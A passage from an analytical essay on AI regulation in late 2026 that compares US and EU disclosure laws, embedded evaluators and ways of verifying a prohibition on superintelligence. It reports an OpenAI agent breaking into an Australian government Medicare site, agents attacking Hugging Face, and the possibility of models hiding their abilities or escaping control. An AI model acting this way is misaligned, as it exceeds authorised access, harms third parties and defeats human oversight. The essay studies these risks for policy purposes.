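| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
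| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The summaries of internal risk matter most for superintelligence, because a company could build a superintelligence without releasing anything. In California, a large developer must send them every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a similar rule in Illinois. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models, but legislators replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries,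 according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the yearly independent audit the most significant difference between Illinois's law and the other two state laws. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that auditors must get unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. But the auditor's job is to check whether the developer complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework might pass every year.

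The American penalties are small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's would be $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. A fine that small is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to disclose something if doing so would mean losing a major product, though the embarrassment of a lawsuit might.

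### What developers still decide

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, which thresholds they use and what they do when a model reaches one. Developers choose the thresholds themselves, and they can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions.

A developer must follow its published framework or risk a penalty, so its lawyers have a reason to promise as little as possible. This helps explain why Anthropic has the two frameworks that Mowshowitz complains about, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and a Responsible Scaling Policy that he regards as the real one.

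Anthropic could reply that a voluntary policy can go further than the law, and that companies would make fewer voluntary promises if breaking one could bring a fine. That is a fair reason to have two documents, but it means officials can't enforce the one that guides the company's decisions. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring developers to give the regulator any internal safety policy that differs from the published one and to explain the differences. Even the existing reports are worth having, since Mowshowitz finds that those from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google often contain facts that are alarming or embarrassing for the companies.

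### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read both public and non-public files.

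OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. The agent also created a small test file on the server, which shows that it could write files as well as read them.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The date of the public announcement comes from a Ukrainian news report, 24 Kanal's *AI-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий портал Австралії та отримав доступ до закритих даних*.

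| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the website (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the security flaw | 88 |
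| About 19 September | The prime minister's office found out | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public | 97 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, which it found while reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts". It then wrote to an inbox for public reports of security flaws instead of contacting the government directly. Albanese called the way it notified Australia unacceptable. He had good reason to complain, but his own officials took nine days to pass the news to his office.

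Probably none of the four laws would have made OpenAI tell Australia sooner. New York's and Illinois's had not taken effect. California's had, but it defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent got around the Australian government's controls, and nobody was hurt. Legislators had deliberately limited some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

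The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires serious consequences, such as a death or major disruption to critical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, which might cover a case like this if the model were subject to the code. But that report would have gone to EU authorities, and a report under SB 53 to California authorities, and neither law required OpenAI to tell the owner of the computers.

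If California's deadline had applied and OpenAI had owed the report to Australia, the report would have been due on 27 August, counting from 12 August. That is two weeks before the actual email. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, nearly four weeks before the email. OpenAI might still have disputed when the reporting period began. The Illinois deadline, for example, runs from when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. A company that was still validating the facts could say that it hadn't reached that point.

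No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", but this agent was never deployed to the public. A better rule would require developers to check their agents' records every week for unauthorized access to other people's computers, and to notify the owners within 72 hours of finding any. If the weekly check had caught the breach, Australia would have known within ten days instead of 83. Companies would object that many reports would be trivial. Some would be, but a government could sort them with an automated system.

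### Anthropic's evaluators

An embedded evaluator might find incidents that a company has missed or would prefer not to discuss. Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. On 29 September both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not break any law.

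Anthropic has since given six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can criticize those redactions in public without revealing what it had to remove.

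Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier for now and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they evaluate and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is hard to reconcile with this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators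 shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An Accenture employee who found a serious problem might have to consider how publishing it would affect the partnership.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees about the models that existed on 15 July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report and other confidential data, and an outsider reading only the public version would have had difficulty making that judgement.

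The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. If Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimates, it would have made as much progress in those 113 days as it previously made in about seven months. METR's separate report on the speed of research contains redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

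### OpenAI's evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

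The fourth, Apollo Research, has the clearest published terms. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the people or systems controlling them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo will publish two reports. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

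Altman had promised "employee-like access", but the evaluators' access falls well short of that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to and can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, the company has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These restrictions matter because an evaluator often doesn't know what to ask for until an employee mentions it.

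OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the evaluators will have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. That may be true for the questions they are studying, but Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was one of the main reasons for having embedded evaluators.

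Mowshowitz also reports criticism from three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary. The researchers' dispute with OpenAI may bias them, but the published terms support their main complaint. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

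Evaluators who get more access may not have time to use it. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. If each had read for eight hours a day at 30 seconds per item, together they could have covered about 17,000 of the more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the results were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Evaluators will therefore need better tools as well as more staff, and they may have to use AI from the companies they are investigating.

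### What disclosure adds to a prohibition

Disclosure could help governments decide when to impose a prohibition. Brookings, an American think tank, sees SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation without stopping AI development. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research wants governments to receive reports on how far companies have automated AI research. A law could specify in advance which reported results would trigger a ban on further training, so that legislators wouldn't have to start negotiating during an emergency.

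Quarterly reports might be too slow. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows by about two-thirds between reports. The reports would have to be more frequent, or the threshold low enough to allow for the delay. Evaluators working inside the company could also warn the government between reports.

Disclosure would also leave records that inspectors could use to verify a prohibition. The EU can ask developers how much computation they used to train a model, which the draft treaty would limit. Inspectors could compare that figure with the number of chips in a data centre and the electricity it consumed. Records from before the ban would also help them work out which models already existed and who knew how to improve them. But foreign governments would need access to some of this information. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept an American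 evaluator's conclusion if an American company had removed most of the evidence.

The public can act on disclosures too. After the Medicare breach, Australia set up a task force, and the government now has more support for an AI safety law in 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general says were 80 incidents of lost control. METR's findings about Anthropic added to calls for limits on self-improvement. These reactions followed incidents that people survived, and campaigners could use them to argue for a prohibition before a worse incident happens.

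A developer who wanted to evade a prohibition would not report its secret project, so governments would depend partly on employees willing to expose it. The state laws protect them unevenly. Illinois requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting process and to update the employee every month on what they are doing about the report. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. California's law protects some employees, but legislators removed contractors from its scope, even though a contractor who maintains a data centre's cooling system might be the first to notice an undeclared training run.

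Even perfect disclosure can leave the company to decide whether to proceed. Suppose METR found tomorrow that Anthropic was about to train a model that would probably escape human control. METR could warn Anthropic and publish its conclusion, and employees, customers or investors might object, but Anthropic could still go ahead. An official who read the warning in a quarterly summary would need another law to stop the training. Khanna's proposal for auditors who report directly to a federal agency would help only if the agency could order the company to stop immediately, while the auditors' findings were still in dispute.

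## How limited rules perform when a prohibition is absent, national or evaded

A prohibition on superintelligence could fall short in four ways, and limited rules would serve a different purpose in each. Governments might never adopt a prohibition. A single country might adopt one while development continued elsewhere. Many countries might sign a treaty but be unable to check one another's compliance. Or a developer might build a forbidden system without anyone, including the developer, noticing.

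### When there is no prohibition

Without a prohibition, limited rules would have to contain the danger alone, and each would depend on the others. Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at escaping its developer's control. If the company doesn't have to disclose unreleased models, the regulator may not know that the model exists. If there is no waiting period, the model may already be running experiments when evaluators find the problem. And if the regulator can't refuse permission, the company can use the model despite the evaluators' findings.

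Governments have been slow to adopt the power to refuse. Under current US rules, California would receive confidential summaries of the risk, but federal officials would have to improvise a way to stop the model, as the Trump administration did when it suspended Anthropic's models in June.

A self-improvement limit would delay superintelligence but not prevent it. With no prohibition coming, the delay would be worthwhile only if researchers or legislators used it to find something better.

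### When only one country has a prohibition

If the United States banned superintelligence and China didn't, much would depend on how far behind Chinese developers were. Most estimates compare closed models, which stay on their developers' computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, this is a reasonable substitute for comparing the two countries. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, its page *Open-weight models*, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

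| What the researchers compared | How far open-weight models trailed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 | AISI |
| Hacking, by GLM-5.3, in October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

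*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that the real gap is almost twice as wide as public tests show, though it warns that some private tests may make open models look worse than they are. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on 41 security flaws in the Chrome browser. It trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. None of these comparisons covers unreleased models from companies in either country.

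### How long a lead would last

Suppose a follower is L months behind and keeps working at the leader's old pace, while the leader slows to a fraction s of that pace. Each month the follower makes one month's worth of progress and the leader makes only s, so the gap shrinks by 1 − s. The follower catches up after:

L ÷ (1 − s) months

With a four-month gap, the follower would catch up in eight months if the leader works at half its old pace (s = 0.5) and in 32 months if it works at seven-eighths (s = 0.875). A prohibition sets s to zero, so the follower would catch up in four months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's proposal, similarly estimates that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

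In each of these cases the leader ends up four months behind where it would otherwise have been, which is also the longest that one country could delay the global frontier if its rivals didn't slow down. A complete stop causes this delay at once and ends the lead almost as quickly, while a small slowdown takes 32 months to cause it but preserves the lead in the meantime.

Rivals probably would slow down, though, because they learn from the leaders. They read published research, study released models, and train their own models on answers from the leaders' models, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without this help. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be another sign that rivals depend on it, as The Decoder suggests. American companies try to stop their models from answering dangerous hacking questions, which would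 leave a rival with fewer good answers to copy.

To see the effect, suppose the follower makes 0.6 months' worth of progress each month by itself, plus another 0.1 for every month that it trails the leader. Four months behind, it moves at the leader's old pace. As it gets closer, there is less to copy and it slows down:

| Leader's pace | Follower catches up if its pace is constant | Follower catches up if it partly copies |
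|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | After 4 months | After about 5 months |
| Half the old pace | After 8 months | After about 16 months |
| Seven-eighths of the old pace | After 32 months | Never; the gap settles at 2.75 months |

These numbers are invented, but they show that one country could keep a moderate limit on self-improvement without losing its lead. They also give a better reason for a national prohibition than the simple formula does. After catching up, the follower would have nobody left to copy and would continue at 0.6 of the old pace. If superintelligence was 30 months away before anyone slowed down, a complete stop by the leader would postpone it to about 55 months, compared with about 34 months if the leader slowed to seven-eighths of its old pace. But after a complete stop, the follower would build it. Someone who thinks any superintelligence would kill everyone should still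 prefer the complete stop, while someone who mainly fears a Chinese superintelligence would not.

Inferior chips could slow the follower further. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in November to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite their inferior chips, so the controls are unlikely to stop them.

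### Theft

Stealing a model could erase the lead overnight. Large models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive, and a thief could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing data to a hundredth of that speed, the copying would take more than nine days, and its security team would have a much better chance of noticing.

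Developers don't publish enough about their security for outsiders to put a probability on this, and what they have disclosed isn't reassuring. OpenAI took eight days to trace the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, even though they had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. A foreign intelligence service would presumably be harder to detect. Anthropic's repair of 18,000 security problems is a good sign about its efforts, but it also suggests how exposed the company was before.

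A national prohibition wouldn't remove the risk of model theft, because the most advanced existing models would still be on American servers. A thief could use one immediately and, with enough chips, train it further. Limited rules would help if evaluators tested a company's security as well as its models. If companies had to report thefts, the government could also learn of one early enough to prepare, but California's law covers stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. Publishing too much about a company's methods could instead help a rival, which wouldn't need to steal them.

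Governments can at least test foreign models once developers release them, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, but they can't do much about the results. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that people can easily bypass an open model's safeguards, because nobody controls access to it. Testing would therefore warn defenders but not prevent an attack.

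### Whether a national prohibition would stay national

Supporters of a ban expect other countries to join once they understand the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, argues that no government would want to race towards its own destruction. Even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, hasn't used them. If the great powers all thought their survival was at stake, they could pressure a government that disagreed, and use force if necessary, as the United States did against Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

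This seems right about governments that are nearly certain superintelligence would kill everyone. But even according to the same page, a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of extinction. Many people who worry about AI put the odds of extinction closer to 5% than to 100%. A country might also fully understand the danger and hope that somebody else would bear the burden of stopping.

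### When an international prohibition is hard to verify

Chips are the easiest thing to verify. Developers need thousands of expensive, specialized chips to train a frontier model, and only a few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes finding existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, surprise inspections, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers, and tracking new chips from the factory. It doesn't rely on voluntary declarations, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

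Inspectors would then have to determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. MIRI's team thinks inspectors would need continuing physical access at first. Mechanisms that could report a chip's activity remotely are at an early stage, and an owner might be able to defeat them by not installing an update.

Research on better methods is much harder to monitor, as Carlsmith also argues. But MIRI's team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so inspectors could interview many of them. Inspectors could also compare each permitted training run with a list of approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

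If that research continued in secret, counting chips would gradually stop working. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10,000 H100 chips to train today. At that rate, 16 chips could train it in the same amount of time in about six years. The draft treaty lets people keep clusters of that size without monitoring. One discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would bring this forward by almost two years.

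*Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, from the same website as the treaty, answers that it can't. Its authors want to use the time the regime provides to make human researchers much more intelligent through biotechnology, and elsewhere they say that 80 years might be enough. For the example's drop from 10,000 chips to 16 to take that long, inspectors would have to hold efficiency gains to about 8% a year, instead of a tripling each year. The agency could keep lowering its limit on unmonitored chips, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which even MIRI's team considers undesirable and perhaps impossible.

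Most self-improvement limits would be harder to verify between countries than a prohibition on large training runs. Two data centres could run the same model with the same number of chips and the same electricity use, even if one was writing software for a bank and the other was writing the code to train the model's successor. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to read the instructions that engineers gave the model, and neither government would want the other's officials to read its companies' research plans. A rule that allowed only a published list of old models for AI research would be easier to check, but inspectors would still need to know that no newer model was running somewhere else.

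A prohibition would let inspectors concentrate on large training runs, although reinforcement learning can look like ordinary use because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks. Inspectors wouldn't need to know why someone was using a permitted model unless the prohibition also restricted research.

A limit on self-improvement wouldn't stop a government that was cheating on a poorly verified prohibition, because that government would exempt its secret project from both rules. Mandatory evaluation might expose some cheating. If a company declared a small training run but its model performed like one trained with a hundred times as much computation, testers would know that the company had either lied or found a new method. This would work only for models that the testers saw. Transparency duties would help mainly by protecting employees who reported a hidden project and by preserving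 records that inspectors could compare with a data centre's electricity use.

### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

The United States and China are not yet negotiating anything this demanding. They held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of that month they agreed to talk again in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

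In a speech before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the US and China planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. The exchange would be useful for mandatory evaluation, but it wouldn't require either country to test any models.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit he opposed global rules that could restrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries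 to coordinate on safety. A day later Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This doesn't quite contradict his opposition to global rules, since the agreement would be between only two countries. But he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiators would write them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

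Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue. The two presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Their trade truce expires on 10 January, so tariffs and rare earths may take up much of the meeting. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, hopes for an AI safety pact at its own summit in November 2027. Britain will probably make no substantial move this month and begin with private talks, according to a Politico analysis summarized in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

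The incident channel is the most concrete of these plans, and it depends on domestic transparency rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify. OpenAI's agent broke into Australian computers in June, and Australia didn't hear from the company for 83 days. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, the American government might have had nothing to send through the channel.

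Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship allows. He expects China to resist more because it is near enough to the frontier to hope to catch up. If he is right, an international prohibition is far off, and even an international limit on AI self-improvement would require much more trust than the two governments have shown.

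### When a developer crosses the line unnoticed

A prohibition could also fail without anyone cheating. Inspectors can measure the computation used to train a model, but the danger comes from what the model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the draft treaty's ceiling. If methods improved at the usual rate, a developer could train an equally good model within the ceiling about 15 months later. DeepSeek-R1 isn't a superintelligence, but continued improvements could eventually make a legal training run dangerous.

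A developer might create superintelligence without any further training, by getting many copies of an existing model to work together. The treaty in If Anyone Builds It bans superintelligence however it is created, but its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques, such as prompting, that don't change the trained model. An agency that watched for new training methods could miss a superintelligence created this way.

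Mandatory evaluation would be the best safeguard here if evaluators tested the whole system and retested it after any major change in how the company used it. They would still have to recognize a superintelligence that might be hiding its abilities. Incident reports could reveal behaviour that the tests missed. In May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff noticed agents exchanging messages. An outside official who received a report then might have asked what the agents would do next.

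If AI systems did most of the research, a model's abilities might grow a lot between tests. A limit on self-improvement would slow progress, making an unnoticed jump less likely. A waiting period would also keep a model that had already passed the capability threshold from designing an even more capable one while people examined it.

The table compares what each rule would contribute:

| How the prohibition falls short | Self-improvement limit | Mandatory evaluation | Transparency duties |
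|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts one | Delays superintelligence but sets no ceiling | Can stop a dangerous model if the regulator may refuse | Inform a regulator but can't stop anything |
| It binds one country | Might slow rivals who copy; used instead of a ban, could preserve a lead | Warns about foreign models after their release | Can reveal thefts, but too much publication helps rivals |
| Countries can't verify it | Hard to check abroad and easy for a secret project to ignore | Can expose a model that is too good for its declared training | Protect whistleblowers and preserve records |
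| A developer crosses the line unnoticed | Makes sudden jumps less likely and allows time to react | Offers the best chance of noticing, unless the model hides its abilities | Can reveal warning signs outside the tests |

### Monitoring a prohibition without limited rules

A prohibition would also be difficult to monitor without rules of this kind. If governments adopted only the Statement on Superintelligence's single sentence as law, intelligence agencies could still find large data centres with satellites and thermal cameras. But unless an employee spoke up, they might not learn that one was training a forbidden model until somebody used the model.

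The draft treaty avoids this by including its own disclosure and testing requirements. It also includes measures that most limited regimes lack. Inspectors would have to be able to reach every large cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Owners couldn't move chips between sites to avoid monitoring, and would try to keep them apart from ordinary computers, presumably so that inspectors could interpret what they saw. A government with only limited rules would lack these means of finding an undeclared data centre.

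A prohibition that covered only training would also let companies use their existing models to look for training methods that need less computing power, until someone could build a forbidden model on unmonitored chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that once AI can do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures. MIRI's team wanted to stop development before that point. By Anthropic's own index, Claude already led 26% of the company's AI research by August 2026, so a prohibition adopted now would probably also need a limit on self-improvement, including the difficult inspections needed to verify it.

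## Whether limited rules lead to a prohibition or take its place

A prohibition would need inspectors, records of past training and probably a limit on self-improvement, so rules establishing these might seem an obvious first step. Supporters of a prohibition worry that legislators would stop there. Both views could be right, because the same law can train inspectors and make voters less worried, which could weaken demand for a prohibition.

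### How each effect would work

Limited rules could lead to a prohibition by building the capacity to enforce one. Suppose Congress required frontier developers to have new models tested before using them internally, and gave an agency the power to refuse. Within two years, the agency would have staff who could read a company's training records, and a file on every large model in the country. If Congress then decided to ban further training, it could assign enforcement to people who already knew where the chips were and which employees to ask. AI companies might also lobby for an international agreement, since they would want foreign rivals to face the same rules.

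The same law could also take the place of a prohibition. A company whose model had passed the tests could point to the approval whenever someone called for stricter rules. Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, call this "safety-washing", according to Common Dreams. Voters alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face would hear that the government had dealt with the problem. The agency might prefer licensing to a ban, because a ban would leave its testers with little work.

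Some displacement might be acceptable if the law also delayed superintelligence, because campaigners would have longer to win a ban. Suppose that without any limited law, governments have a 10% chance each year of adopting a prohibition, and superintelligence is five years away. The chance that the prohibition comes first is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The table compares this with a law that delays superintelligence by two years:

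| Effect of the limited law | Yearly chance of a prohibition | Years until superintelligence | Chance that the prohibition comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such law | 10% | 5 | 41% |
| Relieves some pressure | 7% | 7 | 40% |
| Relieves a lot of pressure | 5% | 7 | 30% |
| Makes a prohibition easier | 12% | 7 | 59% |

A two-year delay would roughly make up for a fall in the yearly chance of a prohibition from 10% to 7%. A law that delayed superintelligence by only three months would do net harm if it lowered that chance below about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that campaigners have more reason to worry about weak rules than strict ones, even if both relieve the same amount of pressure for a prohibition.

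### The 1963 test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in October 1958. They failed largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. Seismographs couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

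That summer the three countries gave up on the full ban and agreed on a partial one in less than two weeks. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Underground tests remained legal as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

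In the treaty's preamble, the parties promised more talks to end all tests "for all time", but testing moved underground instead. The United States had conducted about 350 tests by the end of 1963, and it conducted nearly 700 more before it stopped in 1992. The Soviet Union had conducted about 220 by the end of 1963, and almost 500 more followed by 1990. A 1974 treaty limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but it did not enter into force until 1990.

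A full ban on nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996, 33 years after the partial one. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty has not entered into force. It has probably done some good anyway, since North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1998 and 2025.

Part of this delay arose because the partial ban took the place of a full one. In the 1950s, many people opposed testing because fallout was putting radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth. The partial ban removed most of that fallout, and protests faded, though the Vietnam War also drew campaigners away. To win the Senate's approval, President Kennedy promised the military a vigorous programme of underground tests, which a full ban would have stopped.

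But the original talks had already stalled, so the partial treaty didn't cause their failure. Inspection was also only one of the obstacles. Seismographs improved a great deal over the following decades, but the superpowers kept testing until the Cold War ended because they wanted new weapons. Better ways to verify an AI agreement might likewise achieve little while governments still want the most powerful AI.

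In AI development, the equivalent of underground testing is companies' internal use of their models. A law that required tests only before public release could prevent many of the harms that voters notice while companies kept using stronger models internally. *If Anyone Builds It* lists the 1963 treaty among the precedents for its limits on AI training, but the treaty seems to better illustrate why the drafters of those limits distrust smaller steps.

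### The Montreal Protocol

The regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging case, although it began with a similar disappointment. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978. Public interest then faded, plans for wider limits stalled, and the largest producer, DuPont, cut back its research on substitutes. In 1984, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the aerosol ban had taken the place of wider limits.

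In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. It required industrialized countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by 20% from mid-1993, and cut it by half from mid-1998. In June 1990, before the first cut was due, governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline forward from 2000 to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses such as inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010.

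Several conditions made this possible:

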